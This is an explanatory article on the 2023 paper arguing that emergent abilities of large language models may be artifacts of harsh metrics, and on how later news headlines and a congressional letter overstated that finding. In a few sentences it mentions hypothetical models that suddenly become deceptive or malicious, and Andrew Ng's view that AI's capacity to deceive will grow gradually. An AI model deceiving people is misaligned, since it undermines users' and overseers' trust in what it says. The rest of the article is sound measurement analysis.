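# "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?": What the Paper Claimed and What the Headlines Said

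## What did the paper test, and what did it find?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text, which can be a word, part of a word or a digit. Developers often build one design in several sizes, called a model family, and measure size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A model's scale is its size or the amount of data and computation used to train it. Prediction improves steadily with scale, but on certain tasks researchers saw small and medium-sized models fail almost completely and the largest one succeed. They called such abilities emergent. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that these jumps can come from how researchers score the models' answers. The three worked at Stanford, and their paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading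 machine learning conference.

### The jumps that needed explaining

The best-known case was arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (OpenAI, 2020) tested the GPT-3 family on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind, and counted an answer as correct only if it was exactly right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlighted the results for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% right, the 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%.

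Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so it can't be predicted simply by extending the smaller models' performance curve. Performance stays near random guessing until the models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. They collected examples from GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Wei and co-author Rishi Bommasani noted in Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) that performance on other tasks grew predictably.

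Schaeffer and colleagues took two properties of emergent abilities from this literature. The first is sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go from absent to present at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody foresaw the scale at which this would happen. Their doubts concern these sudden jumps. The 2022 definition is broader, since an ability could be missing from small models and present in large ones even if it developed gradually in between.

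Both properties worried people concerned with safety. If abilities can arrive without warning, some of them could be dangerous, and a developer could learn little about the next model by testing today's. Ganguli and colleagues made this point about harmful capabilities that do not exist in smaller models. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, gave the example of hacking, which could enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond. In a later essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, which the mirage paper cites, Steinhardt argued that emergence makes it self-defeating to predict the future purely by extrapolating trends. If the jumps come from the scoring, the outlook is better, because a different measurement might show the ability coming.

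Researchers had suspected the scoring before 2023. The 2022 paper introducing BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, reported that accuracy on a task could improve suddenly with no sudden improvement in cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the correct next token (lower is better). The paper discussed whether the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score, might be partly responsible, and Schaeffer and colleagues credit it for doing so. Wei and colleagues also examined the question. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss kept improving among small models whose scores were near chance. They still judged the metric to be at best an incomplete explanation, because three tasks kept their jumps under metrics that give partial credit, and jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long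 answer to get partly right.

### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into a small mathematical model. It begins with scaling laws, the empirical finding that a family's loss falls along a smooth curve as its models grow. For a model with *N* parameters they write

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α,

where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one, so that loss shrinks as *N* rises. The exact form does not matter to them; they need only smoothness. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Turned round, this gives the probability *p* of a correct token:

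*p* = e^(−loss).

If loss falls smoothly, *p* rises smoothly towards 1.

A chart in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) illustrates this hidden progress. It plots the probabilities that models in the GPT-3 family assign to different answers for 6 times 4. The smallest models favour small numbers near those in the question, somewhat larger ones put weight on multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest give the right answer a high probability. Counting correct answers treats all wrong answers alike, even though a wrong multiple of 6 is closer to multiplication than a small number near those in the question.

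Now suppose that the answer has *L* tokens. Exact string match, which the authors call accuracy in their arithmetic tests, gives 1 if the whole answer is correct and 0 otherwise. All *L* tokens have to be right, and the chance of that is about *p*^*L*. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On average it is about *L*(1−*p*), and lower is better. For an answer of five tokens the two metrics give these results:

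| Chance *p* that a token is correct | Exact-match accuracy (*p*⁵) | Token edit distance (5(1−*p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | about 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | about 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, *p* rises by 0.2 and edit distance falls by one token. Accuracy gains 14 percentage points and then 42, but at lower values of *p* it gains much less, rising only from 0.2% to 3% as *p* goes from 0.3 to 0.5. A plot of accuracy against scale will therefore show a flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even though *p* rises steadily. Longer answers make this effect stronger.

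Miranda gave an everyday version in an interview, AIhub's *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), in which a school pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit. OpenAI's researchers had found GPT-3 making the same mistake. A model that adds 4,812 and 1,394 and answers 5,206 has dropped one carry and got one digit wrong. If each digit is a token, the answer's edit distance is 1, but its exact-match score is 0, the same as for gibberish.

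Small tests make the flat part of the curve look flatter. A model whose true accuracy is 3% will score zero on a test of 20 questions about half the time (0.97²⁰ is 0.54), which makes it look unable to do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution, since a test with *n* questions cannot measure differences smaller than 1/*n*. One of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues counted as emergent, on logical arguments, had only 32 examples, so the lowest possible score above zero was just over 3%. Testing few large models also makes improvement look more sudden. The GPT-3 family went from 13 billion parameters straight to 175 billion, so a rise spread over that range would appear as one steep line.

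Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because the model only has to pick one option rather than get a long string of tokens right. Multiple choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model that puts 49% on the correct one scores 0, and a model that puts 51% on it scores 1. The Brier score is a continuous alternative based on the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Those two models get Brier scores of 0.26 and 0.24, where lower is better. If models start to favor the correct option on many questions at about the same scale, the average grade jumps while the average Brier score changes gradually.

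This part of the argument answers one objection from Wei and colleagues, that jumps also appear on classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues have a partial reply to the other, which concerns partial-credit metrics. Two of the metrics in the 2022 check, BLEU and ROUGE, reward stretches of text that an answer shares with a reference answer. In the mirage paper's simulations, both BLEU and a variant of ROUGE fall steeply when the error rate per token rises only from, say, 5% to 10%. Finding a jump under BLEU therefore doesn't show whether it would remain under a linear metric. The simulations leave out BLEURT, which the 2022 check also used.

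The paper's model makes two assumptions. First, the formula *p*^*L* treats errors on different tokens as independent. The authors say in a footnote that this is not true, but that the approximation still gives curves of the right general shape. Independence fails for sums because one slip can spoil the neighbouring digits. When errors cluster like that, a language model gets whole answers right more often than *p*^*L* would suggest. Second, the formula assumes the same error rate for every token. In an appendix, the authors say that this is not true either, and they acknowledge that one of their approximations is crude.

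The argument depends more on the assumption that *p* rises smoothly. Scaling laws describe loss averaged over a broad range of text. Ganguli and colleagues had pointed out that any single task is a tiny part of that range, and that loss on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly. Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss on three tasks, at the same scale where the scores rose sharply. So whether *p* rises smoothly needs to be measured separately for each task.

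### Arithmetic with GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues began with the GPT-3 family, including InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions, because outsiders could query these models. In March 2023 OpenAI offered four sizes: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They tested the models on multiplying a pair of two-digit numbers and adding a pair of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

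The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when scored by accuracy. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly with model size. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer grew from one digit to five, while edit distance worsened roughly in proportion to length.

Next they returned to accuracy and generated more test problems, so that they could detect lower scores. Every model in the family, even the smallest, did better than chance, and accuracy rose with size much as their mathematical model predicts. Small tests probably explain little of the original GPT-3 curves, which were already based on 2,000 problems per task. The shape of those curves comes mostly from the shape of the metric, and partly from ordinary graph axes, on which half a percent looks like zero.

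The outputs stayed fixed, so the difference between the two curves can only come from the scoring. This makes the comparison the paper's cleanest evidence, but it covers only one model family and one subject. Each curve also has only four points, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so a real break could go undetected in that 26-fold gap. The re-scoring also doesn't settle which metric matters, since a person who adds two numbers usually wants the right sum.

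### The survey of BIG-Bench

The authors had no access to the other model families with reported jumps, so they turned to published results. They reasoned that jumps caused by a model's ability at a task should appear under any reasonable metric, while jumps caused by the scoring should appear mainly under a few harsh ones.

To search BIG-Bench they borrowed an "emergence score" from its authors. For each combination of task, metric and model family it takes the gap between the best and worst performance and divides it by the typical change from one model size to the next:

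(max *y* − min *y*) / √median((*yᵢ* − *yᵢ*₋₁)²),

with a plus sign if the best result comes at a larger scale than the worst. A steady climb scores low, and a long flat line with one leap scores high. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence.

A high score only suggests a jump, so the paper also used a list that Wei compiled by hand in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. By those labels, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those four, multiple choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

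That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. A metric used on most of the tasks will show most of the jumps whether or not it causes them, and several of the 39 metrics, such as scores for gender bias, are too narrow to have shown many. The paper responds that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that the jumps don't appear under the others. It also warns that a few curves may seem to jump by chance, since at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make about 88,000 combinations.

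Re-scoring the same outputs avoids the problem of uneven use of metrics. This was possible for one model family, LaMDA, because its outputs were available through BIG-Bench. The paper took the tasks on which LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. As with GPT-3, the task and model stayed the same and only the metric changed.

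The researchers had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which limits how far their result extends. By Wei's count, 42 of the 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks first showed their jump in PaLM. Another 51 entries on Wei's list, subjects from an exam-style test called MMLU, came from Chinchilla. The researchers could count these cases by metric but could not rescore the models' outputs, and the paper lists the closed models among its limitations.

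### Jumps made to order in vision networks

The last test, on vision models, reversed the approach of the language experiments. Miranda said the language experiments went from a harsh metric to a soft one to see the jump vanish, while the vision experiments went from soft to harsh to see whether a jump would appear. Vision was suitable for this test because the authors knew of no reports of abrupt abilities there.

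They trained three kinds of network at a range of sizes:

- Autoencoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, worked on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs. Their average error fell smoothly with size. The authors then invented a metric that counts an image as rebuilt only if its error is below a cutoff, and for certain cutoffs an ability to reconstruct images seemed to switch on.
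- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters from a collection called Omniglot. Accuracy on single characters rose with size. When the authors gave credit only for getting every character in a short sequence right, the curve took on the look of a published emergent ability.
- Convolutional networks read handwritten digits, and again a smooth rise became abrupt once a network had to read a whole batch of digits without a mistake.

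These experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump, because Schaeffer and colleagues chose the metric and could see the smooth curve underneath. They say they picked the cutoffs and batch sizes to get that result. The experiments don't identify the cause of any particular jump in a language model, where a real change in the model could produce the same curve, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that some emergent abilities may be real.

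## How strongly did the paper word its conclusion?

Schaeffer and colleagues stated that last acknowledgement explicitly only in the version that NeurIPS published. They had posted a first preprint (a text made public before peer review) on 28 April 2023 and a revised one on 22 May. All three versions use the same kinds of test, with GPT-3, BIG-Bench and vision networks, but the wording of the conclusion differs between them, and some sentences in each version are much firmer than others.

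### Cautious and firm sentences in the same paper

The title is a question, and Schaeffer and colleagues were similarly tentative when they announced the preprint, writing that they "ask whether" the researcher's choices might explain emergent abilities better. The introduction also treats the idea as a "possibility". The abstract ends with the hedged claim that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". This claim commits them to little, because it would hold even if one model family gained an ability abruptly through some peculiarity in its training.

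Other sentences are much bolder. In the abstract of the conference version, Schaeffer and colleagues write that emergent abilities appear because of the chosen metric, "rather than due to fundamental changes in models with scale". In the heading of the figure on their mathematical model, they write that the abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics". In two consecutive captions on the GPT-3 results, they write that "claimed emergent abilities evaporate", first with a different metric and then with better statistics. They also write that three factors can "fully" explain sharp changes: the metric, too few test questions and too few large models.

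In context, the abstract's sentence claims less than it seems to. The paper presents it as an "alternative explanation", which it then tests, and limits it to "a particular task and model family" with the outputs held fixed. But soon afterwards it says the authors "make, test and confirm" the explanation's predictions, and it never specifies whether the explanation covers some emergent abilities, most or all. A general statement can be true without covering most cases. For example, "mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even though most mosquitoes don't. Readers therefore have to infer how many abilities the paper means, and can easily assume it means all of them.

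The captions have a similar problem. Those that use "evaporate" concern two arithmetic tasks and one model family, but their wording doesn't include that limit. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses both the cautious and the firm wording. It says in the running text that emergent abilities "might be a mirage", then repeats the line about evaporating in a caption a few lines below. Some readers keep only the firm version. In March 2026, a reading group at Stanford asked "Is this real?" on a slide about emergent abilities and listed Schaeffer and colleagues' answer as "no".

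The paper gives its plainest caution in a disclaimer on page 9 of the conference version, where the authors write that they do not mean to rule out emergent abilities in large language models. A reader who stops at the abstract and the figures will probably miss it.

### How the wording changed

In the first preprint's abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their explanation "suggests" that existing claims of emergent abilities "are creations of the researcher's analyses". They also reported "strong supporting evidence" that emergent abilities may not be a fundamental property of scaling. By May they had dropped "strong" and replaced the sentence about creations with one that attributes emergent abilities to the researcher's choice of metric. In both abstracts, they contrast their explanation with fundamental changes in the models.

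Elsewhere the May revision was firmer than the first preprint. According to a transcription by Maness, a forum user, the original caption to the figure on the mathematical model concluded that emergent abilities "may be creations of the researcher's analyses". In May the authors wrote instead that the abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics". They softened this in the conference version, writing that the choice of metric can explain the observation, which "does not require fundamental changes" in the models.

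The last of these changes affects the logic as well as the tone. "Created by" names the cause, whereas "does not require" means only that a metric is enough to produce such a curve. The vision experiments showed that it is, but this leaves open what happened in any given language model.

Other passages changed in the same direction between May and the conference:

| Passage | May preprint | Conference version |
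|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 results | "the source of emergent abilities is the researcher's choice of metric" | the choice of metric can explain "the observation of emergent abilities" |
| Role of the metric | "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities" | "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" |
| Reply to a rival explanation | the abilities "are induced by the researcher" | they "can be induced by the researcher" |
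| Disclaimer | earlier claims "might likely be a mirage" | "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages" |

The passage on the metric's role changed the most. The May version said the metric likely accounted for everything, while the conference version said it might account for part.

The rival explanation in the table comes from Caballero and colleagues, who fit performance with several power laws joined at breaks. In their view, a jump can be real because the trend itself changes at a break. In the May version, Schaeffer and colleagues only contrasted their work with this explanation. In the conference version, they wrote that both explanations could be true, and that some emergent abilities "might genuinely be abruptly appearing" while others come from the metric.

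They also wrote more about a hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues, which the May preprint had covered in one sentence as depending on "strong data assumptions". Michaud and colleagues suggest that language modelling may consist of many separate subtasks, and that larger networks can learn more of them. A network would then be unable to do a task that combines several subtasks until it was large enough to have learned them all. In the conference version, Schaeffer and colleagues call this "a very interesting hypothesis" and say it merits more study.

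The disclaimer dates from the first preprint. TechTalks' *Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?* (2023) reported it on 17 May, before the revision. In the May preprint, it appeared in the closing discussion, immediately before the positive message that the emergent abilities claimed in four earlier papers "might likely be a mirage". Those papers were the GPT-3 paper, the BIG-Bench paper, and the papers by Ganguli and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, which included the best-known reports of emergence. "Might likely" is an awkward hedge, since "might" signals a possibility and "likely" a probability. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* quotes the same phrase from the first preprint, but a subheading changes it to "probably a mirage".

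For the conference version, the authors moved the disclaimer to the start of a new limitations section and dropped the list of four papers. The message now covers only "some" earlier claims, but the wording about those is slightly firmer, with "appear to be" replacing "might likely be".

In the new section, the authors make another concession that bears on the word "mirage". They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no studies of whether people judge answers in an all-or-nothing way. If people do, a jump in exact-match accuracy could be a jump in what people care about, even when edit distance improves smoothly. This is in tension with the reasoning behind the BIG-Bench survey, where the authors expected a real emergent ability to appear under every reasonable metric.

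Their advice to other researchers changed too. In May they warned that anyone who uses accuracy needs enough data to avoid "invalid scientific conclusions". In the conference version, they wrote that continuous or linear metrics are "probably better for accurate scaling forecasts" and that researchers who prefer harsher metrics may need a lot of data. On this account, harsh metrics are still poor for forecasting, but researchers with other aims may have good reason to use them.

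None of these changes resulted from different experimental findings. The conference version adds the simulation of BLEU, which if anything supports the metric explanation. The published text does not include a reason for the new wording.

The conference version softened only some of the May wording. It keeps the abstract's contrast between the metric and fundamental changes, the "created by" heading and the captions with "evaporate". One edit to the abstract removed a qualifier, changing "alleged emergent abilities evaporate" to "emergent abilities disappear" in the claim about using different metrics or better statistics. NeurIPS's web page for the talk by Schaeffer and colleagues still has the May abstract.

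Schaeffer and colleagues also wrote a shorter abstract for a workshop at ICML 2023, another machine learning conference. Its wording is somewhere in between. It attributes emergent abilities to the choice of metric but leaves out both the contrast with fundamental changes in the models and the hedge about a fundamental property of scaling. It describes the work as "challenging a popular conception".

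### Three claims of different strength

Readers can take three different claims from these sentences, and the versions of the paper do not treat them alike:

| Claim | First preprint | May preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some reported jumps depend on the metric | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted |
| All reported jumps depend on the metric | Suggested | Called likely, and asserted in a caption | Suggested by the abstract and a caption, left open in the later sections |
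| Models cannot have emergent abilities | Disowned | Disowned | Disowned |

The re-scoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA directly supports the claim about some jumps, so the paper could have used stronger wording than "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities."

Extending this to all reported jumps requires an inference, because most of the BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list first showed their jump in PaLM, whose outputs the authors could not re-score. PaLM's jumps appeared under the same harsh metrics as the others, and such metrics are known to produce jumps, so the metric is a plausible explanation for PaLM as well. But "likely wholly responsible" was a strong conclusion to draw from two re-scored model families. The later sections of the conference version match the evidence better than the May wording did, but the abstract doesn't carry the same limit. Readers could naturally take "emergent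 abilities appear due to the researcher's choice of metric" as a statement about every reported case.

The claim that models cannot have emergent abilities is different because it covers untested abilities and models that haven't been built. Even if scoring caused every jump reported by 2023, a later model could still acquire some ability abruptly. A re-analysis of past results could not rule that out, so the disclaimer doesn't withdraw anything the experiments had established. In the preprints, the disclaimer is also narrower than it looks, because the same sentence casts doubt on the emergent abilities in all four of the cited papers. Quoting only the disclaimer makes the preprints sound more modest than they were.

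An early article in The Decoder noted that the paper had not ruled out emergent abilities, and asked whether some might already exist. It suggested in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, as a candidate. The paper's GPT-3 tests could not settle that, because every prompt contained two solved examples and the paper did not compare the results with prompts that had none.

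## How did the question become a verdict in headlines and in policy?

Emergent abilities were already a public worry when Schaeffer and colleagues posted their preprint on 28 April 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and warning of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". On 16 April the television programme *60 Minutes* had told viewers that AI models were teaching themselves unexpected skills, and that Google's chatbot Bard had translated Bengali without any training in it. Reporters could therefore present the paper as an answer to a public fear, as well as a dispute among researchers about measurement. When Schaeffer and colleagues announced the preprint, they wrote that "the cat is out of the bag", because they had meant to keep it quiet for a couple of weeks.

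### The first headlines

Vice covered the preprint within a week. The headline of *Scary ‘Emergent’ AI Abilities Are Just a ‘Mirage’ Produced by Researchers* ends with "Stanford Study Says", which attributes the conclusion to the study, but it still turns the paper's question into an answer. The article itself is more careful. It quotes the authors limiting their claim to "a particular task and model family" and mentions that they tested GPT-3, by then an older model.

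Vice also changed the meaning of "emergent". Its opening sentence defines an emergent ability as one that a large model suddenly displays and "ostensibly was not designed to possess". Schaeffer and colleagues were asking whether abilities appear sharply and unpredictably as models grow, which has nothing to do with design. Nobody designed GPT-3 to add, yet its largest version got 80% of three-digit sums right in OpenAI's tests, and it would still have that skill if it were scored with a different metric. A reader who combined Vice's definition with its headline would conclude that models don't really pick up skills they weren't designed to have, which the paper doesn't support.

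On 5 May the science news site TechXplore also used the phrase "just a 'mirage'" in a headline, above an article that quotes the authors' disclaimer. Three days later, the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Stanford, the authors' own university, published a news article with the firmest headline of the month. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) has no question mark and doesn't attribute the claim to a study.

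The line under that headline does cite the researchers for the view that large language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts". Schaeffer told the institute only that there is no evidence of the whole being more than its parts, which is a weaker claim because a lack of evidence for something doesn't show that it is false.

The phrase "sum of its parts" also belongs to an older meaning of emergence, which Thomas Woodside explains in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, written in April 2024 for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it is hard to predict from the separate parts, as an ant colony's behaviour is hard to predict from single ants. Woodside argues that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because the abilities come out of training and nobody can read them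 off the individual parameters. That would be true even if every ability improved along a smooth curve, so the re-scoring of GPT-3 and LaMDA can't settle whether a language model is more than the sum of its parts.

The Stanford article reassures readers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at intellectual work in general. Near the top it suggests that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". By the end it drops the "perhaps" and tells readers they needn't worry about stumbling onto AGI by accident. Schaeffer is again a little more cautious there, saying that AGI might still have huge consequences, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper doesn't test this. Its evidence comes from arithmetic, a collection of short benchmark tasks and small vision networks.

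The Stanford HAI article's account of the BIG-Bench survey doesn't match the paper either. The article says that the researchers examined 29 metrics and that 25 showed no emergence. Both the May preprint and the conference version count 39 metrics, of which 4 showed emergent abilities by Wei's labels. Four metrics show emergence in both accounts, so the discrepancy in the total makes little difference to the argument.

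A larger problem is the next sentence's claim that the 25 metrics "reveal a continuous, linear growth in model abilities". In the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues found no jumps under most metrics, but they didn't show that growth was linear under each one. Some of those metrics measure things like gender bias, which isn't an ability. The researchers demonstrated smooth improvement directly only where they re-scored outputs. More than a year later, Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?* repeated the figures of 29 and 25 and the claim of continuous, linear growth. The main professional society for computer scientists publishes the magazine, so the error had by then reached specialist readers.

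Futurism went further than Stanford, reporting in 2023 that the Stanford team argued the "glimmers" of AGI in current systems "are all just an illusion". The article treats emergent behaviour and early signs of AGI as much the same thing, and it contrasts the paper with a claim by Microsoft researchers, which Vice had also mentioned, that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Futurism also quoted the line about "creations of the researcher's analyses" from the first preprint's abstract, but replaced "suggests" with the stronger "The researchers argue that". TechTalks quoted the same words and kept "suggest".

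TechTalks also kept the question in its headline, "Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?", though the paper hadn't tested GPT-4. The Decoder chose "AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged", which is accurate whether or not the challenge succeeds. Both had the same preprint as the outlets with firmer headlines, and both reported the disclaimer. A handful of articles can't show which kind of headline was more common, but they show that a cautious headline was possible from the start.

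### One article, two headlines

The case from the following year is the clearest, because the article's headline changed while its text stayed the same. On 13 February 2024, the science magazine Quanta published Stephen Ornes's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Below the headline, Quanta reported a new study's suggestion that the abilities "actually develop gradually and predictably", but added a condition, "depending on how you measure them". The word "actually" presents gradual development as fact and the condition partly withdraws that claim, but Quanta did include the condition.

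Ornes gave a good deal of space to people who disagreed:

- Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, pointed out that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable," Li said.
- Jason Wei, who had compiled the list of 137 emergent abilities, has argued that the earlier reports were sound, because in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters.
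- Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, praised the way the paper broke down multistep tasks, then added: "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage."
- Xia "Ben" Hu of Rice University expected that larger and more complicated models would show emergence even if measurement explained it away in current ones.

These objections differ in strength. Hu makes a forecast, which no study of existing models could answer. Li and Wei accept that the curves change with the metric, but deny that this makes the abilities predictable or the jumps unimportant. Only Tamkin disputes the finding itself, saying that the literature contains jumps on one-step predictions and under continuous metrics, where we would expect none if the paper's explanation were right.

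In March, Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) reprinted the report with Quanta's headline and subheading unchanged. WIRED reprinted it the same month as "Large Language Models' Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage", with a new subheading. The new subheading still began with "A new study suggests", but it dropped Quanta's "depending on", called the jumps "neither surprising nor unpredictable", and presented them as the consequence of how people measure ability. WIRED kept Tamkin's remark in the text, which contradicts the headline.

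Many people see an article only as a link. On 25 March SharperIron, a discussion site for conservative Christians, published Filings' *‘AI’ Large Language Models’ Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2024), a post that consisted of WIRED's headline and the line beneath it. One commenter added a passage from further down the article. Anyone who read only the post saw a settled finding and did not learn that four people in the article doubted it.

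The report also exaggerates in the other direction, by overstating how abruptly abilities emerged. Ornes writes that when GPT-3 reached 13 billion parameters, its ability changed "as if with the flip of a switch" and it could suddenly add. Communications of the ACM later wrote that at this size GPT-3 could suddenly solve addition problems accurately. But on three-digit addition, the example Ornes uses, the 13-billion-parameter model got only 8% right in the results that Ganguli and colleagues highlighted. Even the original evidence for emergence showed a less abrupt change than either magazine suggested, and readers who expect a sudden jump will think the smooth curve debunks more than it does.

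News accounts also changed details of the experiment. The Stanford team tested four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, but Quanta described the team re-scoring three-digit addition, and Vice used five-digit addition as its example.

### What the authors told reporters

Editors are only partly responsible for this. The most categorical sentence in the Stanford article is a quotation from Schaeffer, the paper's lead author: "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper lists two further causes, small tests and too few large models, and limits its abstract to a particular task and model family. Schaeffer's statement omits those causes and limits. It supported Stanford's headline, which is closer to his statement than to the paper.

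The three authors were similarly firm in their joint email to Vice. They thought many people believed that small models can't do a task at all and that models above some critical size suddenly do it very well. If that were right, they wrote, a trustworthy model might have a successor that unpredictably became "toxic or deceptive or malicious". They continued, "What we found, instead, is that there's no giant leap of capability." This fairly summarizes the edit distance results for their two arithmetic tasks. As a reply to a worry about deceptive models, it goes well beyond their results, because none of their experiments measured toxicity, deception or malice as models grew.

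Yet Vice also quoted an analogy from the researchers that is more careful than the word "mirage". If you rate baseball players by the average distance they hit the ball, their scores will form a smooth spread. If you rate them by whether that average exceeds 325 feet, most will score 0 and a few will score 1. "Both metrics are valid," the researchers said, as long as nobody is surprised when the second one produces a break. On this account, the jump is a real feature of a legitimate measurement. A coach who needs someone to clear a fence 325 feet away has good reason to use the second metric. Futurism reprinted the analogy and attributed it to the paper, although the May preprint doesn't contain it.

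By 2024 the authors' public statements were milder. Koyejo, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that strong claims of emergence depend as much on how researchers choose to measure models as on how the models behave. Koyejo thus attributed a substantial part to the models, whereas Schaeffer's "only" had attributed none. In the spring, AIhub published an interview with Miranda under the paper's title, including the question mark. Miranda said that some work tends to be overhyped, "with an overclaiming of results", and hoped that the paper would make people more sceptical about what they see reported. Miranda gave no examples and was probably referring to the earlier excitement about emergence, but the warning applies equally to several headlines about the paper.

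The milder tone fits the softer wording of the conference version, but different authors were speaking on each occasion, so it doesn't show that anybody changed their mind. Schaeffer's website also uses the hedged form in its one-line summary of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which is that emergent abilities "may be a mirage created by metric choice".

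### From a possible artifact to plenty of time

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, drew a much larger conclusion from the paper in a letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024). The letter opens with a game of hide-and-seek in which Ng's two small children tried to send him to the wrong room but gave themselves away by giggling. Ng takes this as a reminder that most capabilities develop slowly, in people and in AI.

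Summarizing the paper, Ng writes carefully that emergent properties "might be an artifact" of metrics that make a gradual fall in errors look like a sudden jump. Ng compares all-or-nothing scoring to a combination lock, which opens only when every digit is right.

The letter then moves beyond the paper. Ng describes language models from BERT to GPT-3 as points on a continuous spectrum, and says that the Go program AlphaGo surprised the public by beating Lee Sedol after years of gradual improvement. He claims more generally that AI's ability to do mathematics, reason or deceive will grow gradually, as will its capacity for harmful uses. As long as people keep testing and monitoring their systems, Ng is "confident that we will have plenty of time to spot issues in advance".

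The paper supports only the first part of this chain. It doesn't cover deception or misuse, and its curves are plotted against model size, so they don't show how many months separate a harmless model from a dangerous one. Ng bases his claim about deception on a comparison with human learning, and concedes that such comparisons can mislead. The AlphaGo example doesn't help much either, because progress there was gradual and most people were still surprised. In the letter, Ng mostly uses the paper as a respectable scientific example for a view that rests on other grounds, and his confidence goes beyond the paper's "might be."

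### "Debunked" in a letter from Congress

The strongest wording appeared in a letter that six leaders of the US House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, three from each party, sent to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 14 December 2023. President Biden had ordered the creation of an AI Safety Institute at NIST, which would fund outside research. According to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's announcement, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the members wanted NIST to award the money transparently and to hold recipients to the scientific standards of other federally funded research. They complained that findings in AI safety were often self-referential and lacked "the quality that comes from revision in response to critiques".

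In the same letter, the members wrote that an analysis had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Their footnotes identify that analysis as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Microsoft's paper on GPT-4, and cite the 22 May version of the mirage paper.

The two papers address different questions. The Microsoft researchers claimed that one model, GPT-4, could solve novel and difficult tasks without special prompting. Schaeffer and colleagues asked how scores change across a family of models of different sizes. Someone could accept all of their results and still believe that GPT-4 shows sparks of general intelligence, because an ability that improves smoothly with model size can be just as strong as one that appears suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test GPT-4, and neither the May preprint nor the conference version of their paper cites the Microsoft paper.

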